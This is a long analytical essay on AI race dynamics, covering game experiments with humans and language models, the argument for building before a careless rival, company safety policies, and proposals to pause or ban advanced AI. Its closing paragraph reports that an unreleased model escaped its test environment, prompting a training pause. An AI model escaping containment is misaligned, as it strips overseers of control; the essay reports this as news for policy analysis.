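At the two higher risks, two players who raced throughout would earn far less than two careful players. Participants still chose Unsafe often, even at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted less unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. One possible reason, based on the last column, is that a single Unsafe round is enough to beat a careful rival and carries at most a 10% risk in a nine-round race, so the temptation to take a small lead is nearly as strong at 90% as at 60%.

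The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. For a player who was tied with the rival and had just chosen Safe, seeing the rival choose Unsafe multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.9, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Both findings come from exploratory work done after the original predictions failed.

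Another limitation is that the danger was private, as in one of the models in the previous section, so a player who lost the race was safe from her rival's recklessness. Every participant also had a rival, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the unsafe play competition caused.

### Language models as players

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five language models play the ten-round collective-risk game. In the basic version, each group consisted of six copies of the same model, and each model played ten games at each of eleven risk levels from 0% to 100%.

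| Model | Average paid at zero risk (of 40) | Games that reached the target, all risks | Share of best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Unlike the human groups, most of the models hardly responded to the level of risk. All except Grok paid roughly 20 each whether the risk was 10% or 90%, and four of the five paid even when there was no risk. Grok kept paying after its group had reached the target. Qwen usually paid its share for nine rounds and then stopped, so its groups missed the target by one round of payments.

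In separate conversations, three of the models usually identified which plan would pay better, and their answers changed with the risk, but they kept paying the same amount in the game. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own payoff mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna was the only one that switched from paying little to paying its full share, with an average payment of 7.7 at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%.

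Steady cooperation of this kind can also be fragile. Groups of six Gemini models always reached the target, but when a Qwen model replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 games succeeded. The Gemini models contributed exactly their share, so there was no surplus to make up for a partner that stopped contributing at the end.

The five models are the kind companies might deploy in large numbers, and two were versions that don't reason at length before answering, so stronger systems may play differently. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put language models into simplified AI races and checked how well one of them understood the game. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoffs 17%. A reckless move by such a model may therefore only mean that it has lost track of the game.

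### From students to governments

Most of the human players were anonymous students, risking money that the experimenter had just given them. They couldn't sign a treaty or inspect one another's accounts. Governments and companies can, but they also have voters, investors and internal rivals, so the laboratory success rates can't be used to forecast the outcome of an AI race. The comparisons between treatments are more useful, because the researchers changed one thing at a time. They show that a group can understand the odds, have good reason to cooperate and still fail, and that reducing uncertainty about the threshold can help more than reducing uncertainty about the size of the loss.

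A large enough loss can still give people a selfish reason to cooperate when the threshold is very uncertain, an effect that small stakes hide. In the poker-chip game, the dividing line was a range of 15.8 chips because the loss was €15. With a loss of €95 or more, a player would have had that reason to buy her full share even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, provided that the others bought theirs. If a catastrophe is bad enough compared with the cost of precautions, people may be able to cooperate without knowing exactly how much is needed, but each of them would have to believe that her own precautions noticeably lower the risk. Where people don't believe this, Barrett and Dannenberg suggest penalties such as the trade restrictions that helped enforce the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

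In the games, contributions also go into a shared total, so a generous player can make up for a stingy one. AI safety may not work that way. If two companies each build a system that could cause a catastrophe, extra care by one doesn't make the other's system safer unless the other adopts its methods or lets the more careful company go first.

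## Is it right to build because someone more careless would?

A company that fears a careless rival can try to finish first. Doing so may be self-interested, but some developers say it is also better for everyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends heavily on who builds it and how.

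Suppose a careless developer will build superintelligence, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, unless someone else builds it first. A careful developer could build it first with a 10% risk, and nobody can stop the careless one any other way. Refusing would leave the risk at 20%, so building first halves it. With about eight billion people alive, that saves about 800 million lives on average. Someone who wishes that nobody would build superintelligence could still accept this argument, and could see refusing as a way to avoid personal guilt while leaving other people in greater danger.

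Taken alone, the argument puts no upper limit on acceptable risk. It would equally support building at a 90% risk to keep a rival from building at 95%. Amodei does not go that far. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

### What the argument depends on

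The risk falls by half only if the rival would otherwise succeed, the careful developer really is safer, and its entry doesn't speed up the race.

If the rival has only a 40% chance of succeeding, and nobody else would build, the risk without the careful developer is 40% of 20%, or 8%. A careful developer that is certain to succeed would raise it to 10%, even if it always finished first. It lowers the risk only if the rival's chance of success is above 50%. (These sums leave out the benefits of superintelligence, and the other dangers it might remove.)

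A developer can also misjudge its own safety. If it thinks its own risk is equally likely to be 10% or 20%, its average risk is 15%, so finishing first cuts the total by at most a quarter. Worrying about rivals is poor evidence of being careful. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, even Mr Topaz, the careless head of the drone company, worries that someone else will launch drones first and misuse them. Coral, the security expert, replies that fear of a competitor is far more common than fear of what your own system might do.

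Entry can also speed up the race and leave both developers less time for safety work. If the risks rise to 15% for the careful developer and 30% for the careless one, the careful developer must win more than two thirds of the time to bring the total below the original 20%. The table shows how this changes with the size of the effect:

| Increase in both risks | Careful developer's risk | Careless developer's risk | Chance of winning needed to break even | Total risk with even chances |
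|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| One tenth | 11% | 22% | 18% | 16.5% |
| One quarter | 12.5% | 25% | 40% | 18.75% |
| One half | 15% | 30% | 67% | 22.5% |
| Double | 20% | 40% | 100% | 30% |

In general, let *c* be the careless developer's risk if it is alone, *c*′ its risk once it has a competitor, and *a* the careful developer's risk. The careful developer lowers the total if its chance of winning is above

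(*c*′ − *c*) / (*c*′ − *a*)

If the careful and careless developers are equally likely to win, the careful one's entry reduces the chance of catastrophe only if it raises the risk from each by less than a third. Nobody has measured well how much entry raises these risks for real companies. WPXI reports that METR estimates Anthropic is doubling the pace of a year earlier in improving its models at well-specified tasks, largely with help from AI. The estimate doesn't measure how much slower Anthropic's rivals would be without it.

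### Can a careful company win?

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the investor Amber suggests starting a safer drone company with even more money than Topaz has. Coral sees no point in this if another Topaz ends up in charge, which she expects. The extra funding would then raise the "competitive bar" for anyone trying to be first with a secure product.

Coral adds that a competitor might make Topaz rush and cut his chance of building a secure system tenfold. This hardly matters for Topaz, who had almost no chance anyway, but it would matter a great deal for a rival on the steep part of the logistic curve. If competition cut such a rival's odds of success from 4:1 to 0.4:1, the rival's risk of catastrophe would rise from 20% to 71%. A careful developer with a 10% risk would then have to win about 84% of the time to bring the total risk below the original 20%.

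Winning that often would be hard, because careful work takes longer. Better methods don't remove the handicap because, as Coral points out, people can always make a fast, careful method even faster by dropping the care. A careful company therefore needs far more resources than its rival or some other major advantage. Cutting back on testing would improve its chances of winning but raise its own risk. If the developer in the "one half" row let its risk rise from 15% to 20%, it couldn't lower the total even by winning every time.

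Coral may be too pessimistic about finding the right people. One reader of the dialogue described a medical equipment company that sent a trusted manager to security training and hacker conferences for several years, until he could judge consultants and hire real experts. A company in a race may not have that much time.

### Influence without winning

A careful company might also make its rivals safer. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. He adds that Anthropic studies the risks, informs the public about them and argues for regulation.

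There is some evidence that such examples spread. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind for catastrophic AI risks, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also drawn on these frameworks. Amodei also says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it.

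Influence of this kind can change whether entering lowers the total risk. If entry raises the careful company's risk to 15% and its rival's to 30%, and each is equally likely to win, the total falls only if the careful company's influence brings the rival's risk below 25%. If the careful company never wins, its influence must bring the rival's risk below 20%, the level before it entered. Eleven published frameworks show that companies copy one another, but not how much safer the copying makes them.

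The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He thinks Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate, and so a bad trade for encouraging the race. He also notes that Amodei himself accepts that a company can lead by example from second place or tied for first.

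Some safety research requires access to the most capable systems, and governments may pay more attention to a company that builds them. But a company can have most of these advantages by staying near the front without setting the pace, which narrows the case for pushing ahead.

### The unilateralist's curse

The developers most likely to build are often those who have underestimated the danger. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

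The curse doesn't require anyone to be selfish or unusually foolish. Suppose ten groups can each launch a dangerous project, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead. The risk drops sharply if a group may proceed only when a second group agrees:

| Number of groups | Chance that at least one wrongly judges it safe | Chance that at least two do |
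|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
| 5 | 23% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |

If all the groups rely on the same mistaken study, they will tend to make the same mistake. Adding more groups then raises the risk less, but a second opinion is also less useful.

Bostrom and his colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. The groups could share their evidence and discuss it, defer to a vote or a common institution, or each treat the others' disagreement as evidence against its own view. For example, suppose a company initially thought a project was equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It now judges the project safe, but two other companies judge it unsafe, and each of the three is independently right 95% of the time. The company should then conclude that the project has a 5% chance of being safe.

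Conformity can also stop safe projects. If any one of the ten groups could veto a project, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe one dangerous, they would block about 40% of safe projects. Requiring a second opinion or a majority avoids much of this problem.

The curse also weakens the premise that the careful developer is safer. Suppose ten developers would each carry a true risk of 20%, and each is equally likely to estimate its own risk at 10%, 20% or 30%. If only those that estimate 10% decide to build, there is a 98% chance that at least one will, and on average more than three will. Each will believe it is the careful one and halves the risk.

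The careless-rival argument can then lead groups that judged the risk correctly to build too, just as a single sceptic can start a race that the other side fears.

### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

An engineer at a careless company may argue only that somebody equally good would replace her if she resigned. This is a weaker claim than the careful developer's, since she need not believe that she makes the project safer. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975).

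In Glover's best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit takes one person's bowl. A week later the bandits feel guilty, so this time each takes one bean from every bowl of 100 beans. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers are just as hungry as after the first raid. Glover argues that small harms count in proportion to their size, even when nobody can notice them, so each bandit is still responsible for the equivalent of one lunch.

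A similar answer works when one person's act only occasionally matters. If a shop orders chickens in batches of 25, a customer who buys one has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so on average she causes the shop to order one chicken. Likewise, an engineer whose departure has a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe can't say that leaving makes no difference, because the harm is so large.

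Neither answer helps if a replacement is certain and would do exactly the same work. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit proposed another answer, that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if no single act in the set makes a difference. If only ten engineers can do the work, and any one of them could be replaced by the others, they could stop the project by resigning together. But if a hundred others are waiting for their jobs, the ten can't stop it, and Parfit's principle gives them much less reason to resign.

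In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams describes a case similar to that of the careful developer. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Someone who looks only at the consequences will tell George to accept. Williams thinks this ignores George's integrity, because each person has a special responsibility for his own actions that he does not have for other people's.

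This reply seems less convincing when the stakes are as high as in the opening example. If refusing really would double the risk to eight billion people, a founder's wish not to be the one who built the system is a weak reason to refuse.

A better objection is that the comparison leaves out other options. The founder could advise the government, test other companies' systems or campaign for binding rules. If that work would cut the rival's risk from 20% to 14%, it is better than entering the race with an even chance of winning, which leaves a total risk of 15% even if nobody speeds up.

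Being less dangerous than someone else doesn't give a developer permission to build. A burglar who knows that a rougher one is coming tonight can't justify robbing the house by promising to leave half the silver, since he could warn the owner instead. If nobody could prevent the second burglary, he might be right to take the silver and return it in the morning, but then he would be acting on the owner's behalf and should expect to answer to her. A developer that claims to build for humanity's sake has a similar reason to accept outside control.

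### Competitor clauses in company policies

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for careless rivals in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case in which another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements on three conditions:

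- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reports criticism of a shorter statement in which OpenAI said only that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released such a system. The full clause is stricter, but it still ties OpenAI's safeguards partly to those of a careless competitor. If the rival's safeguards stopped 50% of misuse attempts, the third condition would allow the share stopped by OpenAI's safeguards to fall from 95% to 51%. Only the first condition could prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether an increase in risk is "meaningful".

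According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the 2025 clause may not last. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI describes new requirements for evidence of safety during training and says it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its standards.

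Anthropic made a larger change with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026. The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

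The new policy does contain some conditional promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
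| All competitors that have such models, or soon will, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation the careless-rival argument addresses. As in a stag hunt, Anthropic promises to be cautious if it has strong evidence that the other companies are cautious, so one careless company is enough to release it from that promise.

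People disagree about how much the rewrite changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led it says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the company had committed to pausing alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on another copy of the post calls the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". That seems right as far as competitors are concerned. A rival that expects Anthropic to pause whatever happens can plan on that basis. If it expects Anthropic to respond to others instead, it has to consider how its own conduct will affect Anthropic's, which could make it either more careful or more worried.

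Later versions keep the main change. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), repeats almost word for word the passage about pausing alone.

Both companies have since paused or delayed training without knowing whether their rivals would do the same. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and says this put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in the first stage of training for its latest model.

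Anthropic's reason for not promising to pause alone depends on what its rivals would do if it paused. In the example where competition raises the careful company's risk to 15% and its rival's to 30%, the total risk is 22.5% if each is equally likely to win. If the careful company left and its rival slowed down again, the total would return to 20%. If the rival kept hurrying, perhaps because investors and other competitors were now involved, the total would rise to 30%, so the careful company could be right to stay in the race even if it had been wrong to enter.

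### How small risks add up

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from its systems are relatively lower in light of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This can be a sound way for one company to judge its own effect. But if every company reasons this way, together they can create a large risk without any of them making a mistake.

Suppose ten companies each release a system with an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. Together they raise the risk from zero to 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26.3%. But any one company can truthfully say that withdrawing would lower the total only to 24.0%, and the benefits of its system may seem worth the extra 2.3 percentage points.

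The gap is even wider if the companies' systems are substitutes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that terrorists will use an AI system to make a weapon, whether one such system is available or ten. If ten companies each offer one, each company can correctly judge that its marginal risk is zero, because terrorists could use any of the other nine systems, even though the total risk is 20%.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose a company may release a system whenever it adds no more than one percentage point to the existing risk. The first release raises the risk from 0% to 1%, the second raises it to 2%, and after 20 releases it is 20%. Every release follows the rule because the risk it adds becomes part of the baseline for the next. If the company had to measure every increase from the original 0%, the rule would block the second release.

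OpenAI's framework uses both a fixed and a moving baseline. It measures how much more a model helps beginners make biological weapons than the tools available in 2021 did, so later models don't look harmless merely because earlier ones were dangerous. But when OpenAI's advisers decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the current "baseline risk from other deployments", which rises as other companies release dangerous systems.

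Anthropic's policy offers partial protection against this problem. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its investors, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies. Publishing the absolute figure would help outsiders see the total risk but wouldn't by itself reduce it.

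The word "unavoidably" is the weak point in Anthropic's definition. Each company may be unable to avoid the risk from its rivals, but all of them could avoid it together. Anthropic accepts much of this, since it says that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers. A regulator with authority over all ten companies could choose between ten releases and none, which no single company can do.

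## Would slowing or pausing AI development lower the risk?

A slower pace would give developers more time to make AI safe. It could also let a less careful developer take the lead, or leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. Which effect is larger depends on who slows down, when they do it and how they use the time. Developers and governments have five main courses to choose from:

| Course | How it could lower the risk | How it could end in disaster |
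|---|---|---|
| Everyone races on | A careful developer finishes first, and AI helps against other dangers sooner | The winner hasn't had time to make its system safe, or a frightened rival starts a war |
| One developer pauses alone | It fixes its own systems and sets an example | A careless rival finishes first |
| The leader spends its lead on safety | It makes its system safer and still finishes first | The lead is too short, or smaller than the leader thinks |
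| Rivals slow down together, with inspections | Everyone has more time and less reason to cut corners | Someone cheats, or a false accusation leads to conflict |
| States ban superintelligence | Nobody takes the step until it is much safer | A secret project goes wrong, or the enforcers become tyrants |

### What would the extra time buy?

Dario Amodei argued for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He said that AI has begun to help build its own successors, which could make it advance faster than people can learn to control it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment (giving AI systems the goals their developers intend). Under his proposal, companies would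 keep training new models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

For two extra years to halve the risk, safety work would have to cut it by about 29% a year. That is fast, but possible in Bostrom's multi-stage scenario once the dangerous system exists. A two-year pause at that point would lower a 50% risk to about 25%. If developers instead paused for two years before the system existed, and the risk fell by only 10% a year, the risk would still be about 40% when the system arrived.

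Bostrom therefore thinks a late pause would probably achieve more than an early one. He also warns that if people pause too early and it seems to achieve nothing, they may refuse to pause again when it would help more. Amodei can reply that researchers already have plenty to work on, since he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

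The rest of society also needs time to prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that developers may have to slow down so that society can "harden around some of these new capability levels". For example, if a new model can find hidden flaws in widely used software, delaying its release lets programmers fix the flaws before criminals can exploit them. Governments can use the delay to pass laws and hire people who understand the technology.

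Bostrom worries that a campaign for a pause could instead produce "safety theater", with companies filling in forms while the real dangers remain. A rule that allowed a launch once a system met a safety standard would avoid some of this, because paperwork alone wouldn't be enough. He grants that such a rule might in theory be better than a moratorium, but doubts that regulators could write the standard precisely enough.

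A joint slowdown could also reduce the pressure to cut corners. If everyone has to wait three months before training a larger model, a company can spend those months on safety without falling behind. But if companies could still compete in ways the rule doesn't cover, such as buying more chips or hiring more engineers, they would have reason to put their money there.

If superintelligence would cure the diseases that now kill people, delaying it also means more deaths. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about seven million people, or 0.09% of the world's population, would die during a six-week delay. On a simple count of lives, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of killing everyone by more than 0.09 percentage points. With the 2.5% yearly death rate in Bostrom's models, that threshold would rise to about 0.3 points at most.

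The objection is much stronger against long delays. If launching today carried a 20% risk, a ten-year delay could not improve the prospects of people now alive, even if it removed all of that risk, because about 22% of them would die in the meantime at that death rate. Supporters of a long delay can answer that narrower AI systems might supply some of the cures, or that future generations also count.

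### Can the careful slow down first?

If only the developers who take the danger seriously stop, those who carry on will be less careful on average. Suppose four developers are equally likely to finish first, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if either of the two careful ones does and 30% if either of the two careless ones does. The overall risk is then 20%. If the careful developers stop, it rises to 30%, and if the careless ones stop, it falls to 10%. A slowdown that applies to all four leaves their chances of finishing first unchanged and gives each time to lower its risk.

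Bostrom warns that a partial ban on AI development could drive the work underground or into less cooperative states. If the ban exempted national security, it could move the work from companies into military projects, which might be more secretive, more interested in weapons and less competent at alignment.

The leader can avoid this problem by pausing only while it stays ahead. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. It is also unlikely to become a permanent ban. If the case for more safety work is very strong once the lead is gone, the competitor may agree to stop too.

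The drawback is that leads are short. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A single American company might therefore have three months to spend, while all of them acting together might have nine. The table shows what each pause would do to a 20% launch risk:

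| Rate of safety progress | Three-month pause | Nine-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 19.5% | 18.5% |
| As fast as in Bostrom's scenario once the system exists | 15% | 12% |

Cooperation among American companies could be useful even if China refused to join, but only if safety work progressed quickly during the pause. The companies would also have to know how far ahead of China they were. If they thought they had nine months and really had four, they would lose the lead before they finished the safety work.

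A leader's restraint can also encourage a laggard to sprint, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. The New Indian Express opinion piece *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that Amodei assumes China will behave this way and so wants to keep advanced chips from it. It points out that in the race model the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. It suggests that Amodei's essay should have devoted more than one sentence to sharing AI incident data with Beijing.

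Even if chip controls don't persuade anyone to stop, they could still lengthen American companies' lead, giving them more time to slow down. But the controls may also make a joint agreement harder to reach. Alberto's blog post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's *Global Times*, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

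### Slowing down together

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each company would give a team of independent evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments, since an agreement between competitors to slow down may break antitrust law. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with China at four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

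In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would stop companies from immediately using a much more capable model to improve its successors. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that the initial wait would be about 60 to 90 days, with limited exceptions for safety work, and that a regulator could extend it considerably. Anthropic said it would start with a 14-day wait of its own. Amodei compared the idea to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

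The comparison is apt, because a fixed wait slows development more as AI gets faster at building its successors. Suppose a company uses each model to build the next and does no other work on capabilities during the wait:

| Time to build the next model | Models a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
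| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

Cutting the time to build a model from 120 days to 10 makes progress 12 times as fast, but only about twice as fast if there is also a 90-day wait for each model. In practice the wait would slow progress less than this, since researchers could keep working with the previous model. A wait also limits how often new models appear but not how much better each one is, so it offers little protection if a single jump in capability is dangerous.

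OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to UA.News, the limits would rise in stages, and a company would have to show it had reliable safeguards for each stage before entering it. The first test would be whether people could see and understand what the model was doing.

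OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. On enforcement, Amodei wants a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, whereas OpenAI's essay doesn't say what the government's role should be or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

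Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would keep out competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. Amodei says the rules he proposes should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most small firms, but he leaves regulators to decide where that line falls. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation, because companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, while the argument over AI is happening in public. Even a rule that benefits the company that proposed it can make everyone safer.

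Amodei still opposes a complete pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei's main reason, that authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, seems to apply only to a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. If Amodei said no, his case would have to rest on the benefits of AI and on his belief that companies can build it safely.

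### Banning superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better AI algorithms. They think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. According to Bostrom, the treaty they propose would have no end date, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with the help of people genetically engineered to be more intelligent.

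Whether a ban would lower the risk depends on how dangerous the years under it would be and whether safety work would continue. Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. The table shows the total risk from a 20-year ban followed by a launch:

| Yearly risk of catastrophe during the ban | Launch risk falls by 2% a year | Launch risk falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15% | 4% |
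| 1% | 29% | 20% |

The yearly risk during a ban comes from secret projects and from dangers that superintelligence might have removed, such as engineered diseases. If that risk is 1%, a ban is no better than launching superintelligence today, even when safety work goes well. A ban on AI research could also slow safety work, because researchers would have fewer advanced systems to study.

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all this and still want the ban. If launching today carried a 95% risk, even the worst combination in the table would lower the total risk to about 70%. Much of the disagreement about a ban is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence would be if launched today.

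Another objection is that computing power would pile up during a pause. If the computing power available for AI doubled every year, developers would have 16 times as much after four years without large training runs. If they used it all as soon as the pause ended, AI could improve very suddenly, and people would have no experience with the systems in between. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would largely prevent this, because it also covers computing infrastructure and algorithms. A shorter pause could end gradually. If developers were allowed to double the size of their largest training runs only once every six months, they would need two years to use all the extra power.

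Stopping work on chips and algorithms requires much more intrusive enforcement, though. Bostrom fears that a strong global authority could lead towards totalitarian rule, while a weak one would leave the work to countries that refused to sign or cheated. Supporters can reply that inspecting a few large data centres isn't the same as watching everyone, and that whoever built the first superintelligence might gain far more power than any inspector. This reply is strongest while dangerous systems need large data centres. If they could eventually run on ordinary computers, as Bostrom warns, enforcement would fail unless it reached into homes and offices.

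A ban may also outlast its purpose. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. Each time the launch date arrived, people might find the immediate danger too frightening and postpone it again. If the parties could agree on conditions for a launch, writing them into the treaty would make postponing it harder.

### Deterrence without a treaty

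In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different way to restrain rivals. They argue that a country about to gain a decisive advantage from AI would threaten other countries' survival, so those countries would try to stop it. They could sabotage its training runs secretly, attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every country expected this, none would gain by trying to get ahead. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

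Deterrence doesn't require a treaty, which makes it attractive when governments don't trust each other. But each country has to know what its rivals are building and guess correctly when an ordinary project has become a bid for dominance. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a country wrongly concludes a rival has made such a bid and attacks, and that one in five of these attacks starts a major war. The risk of a major war would be 1% a year, or almost 10% over a decade.

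The same threat is a problem for anyone who hopes to win the race through a government crash programme, and it is one reason Katzke and Futerman think a state-led race would defeat its own purpose. Hendrycks and his colleagues would use the threat to discourage the race, but Katzke and Futerman see it as a reason for states to cooperate. Cooperation would be safer than relying on every country to interpret the others correctly for years.

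### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, but did not ask for an immediate pause. They wrote that these tools don't exist yet, and that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone.

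OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In June, Anthropic had become the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios.

OpenAI then paused some of its own training. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a narrower pause. The company stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models meant for release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

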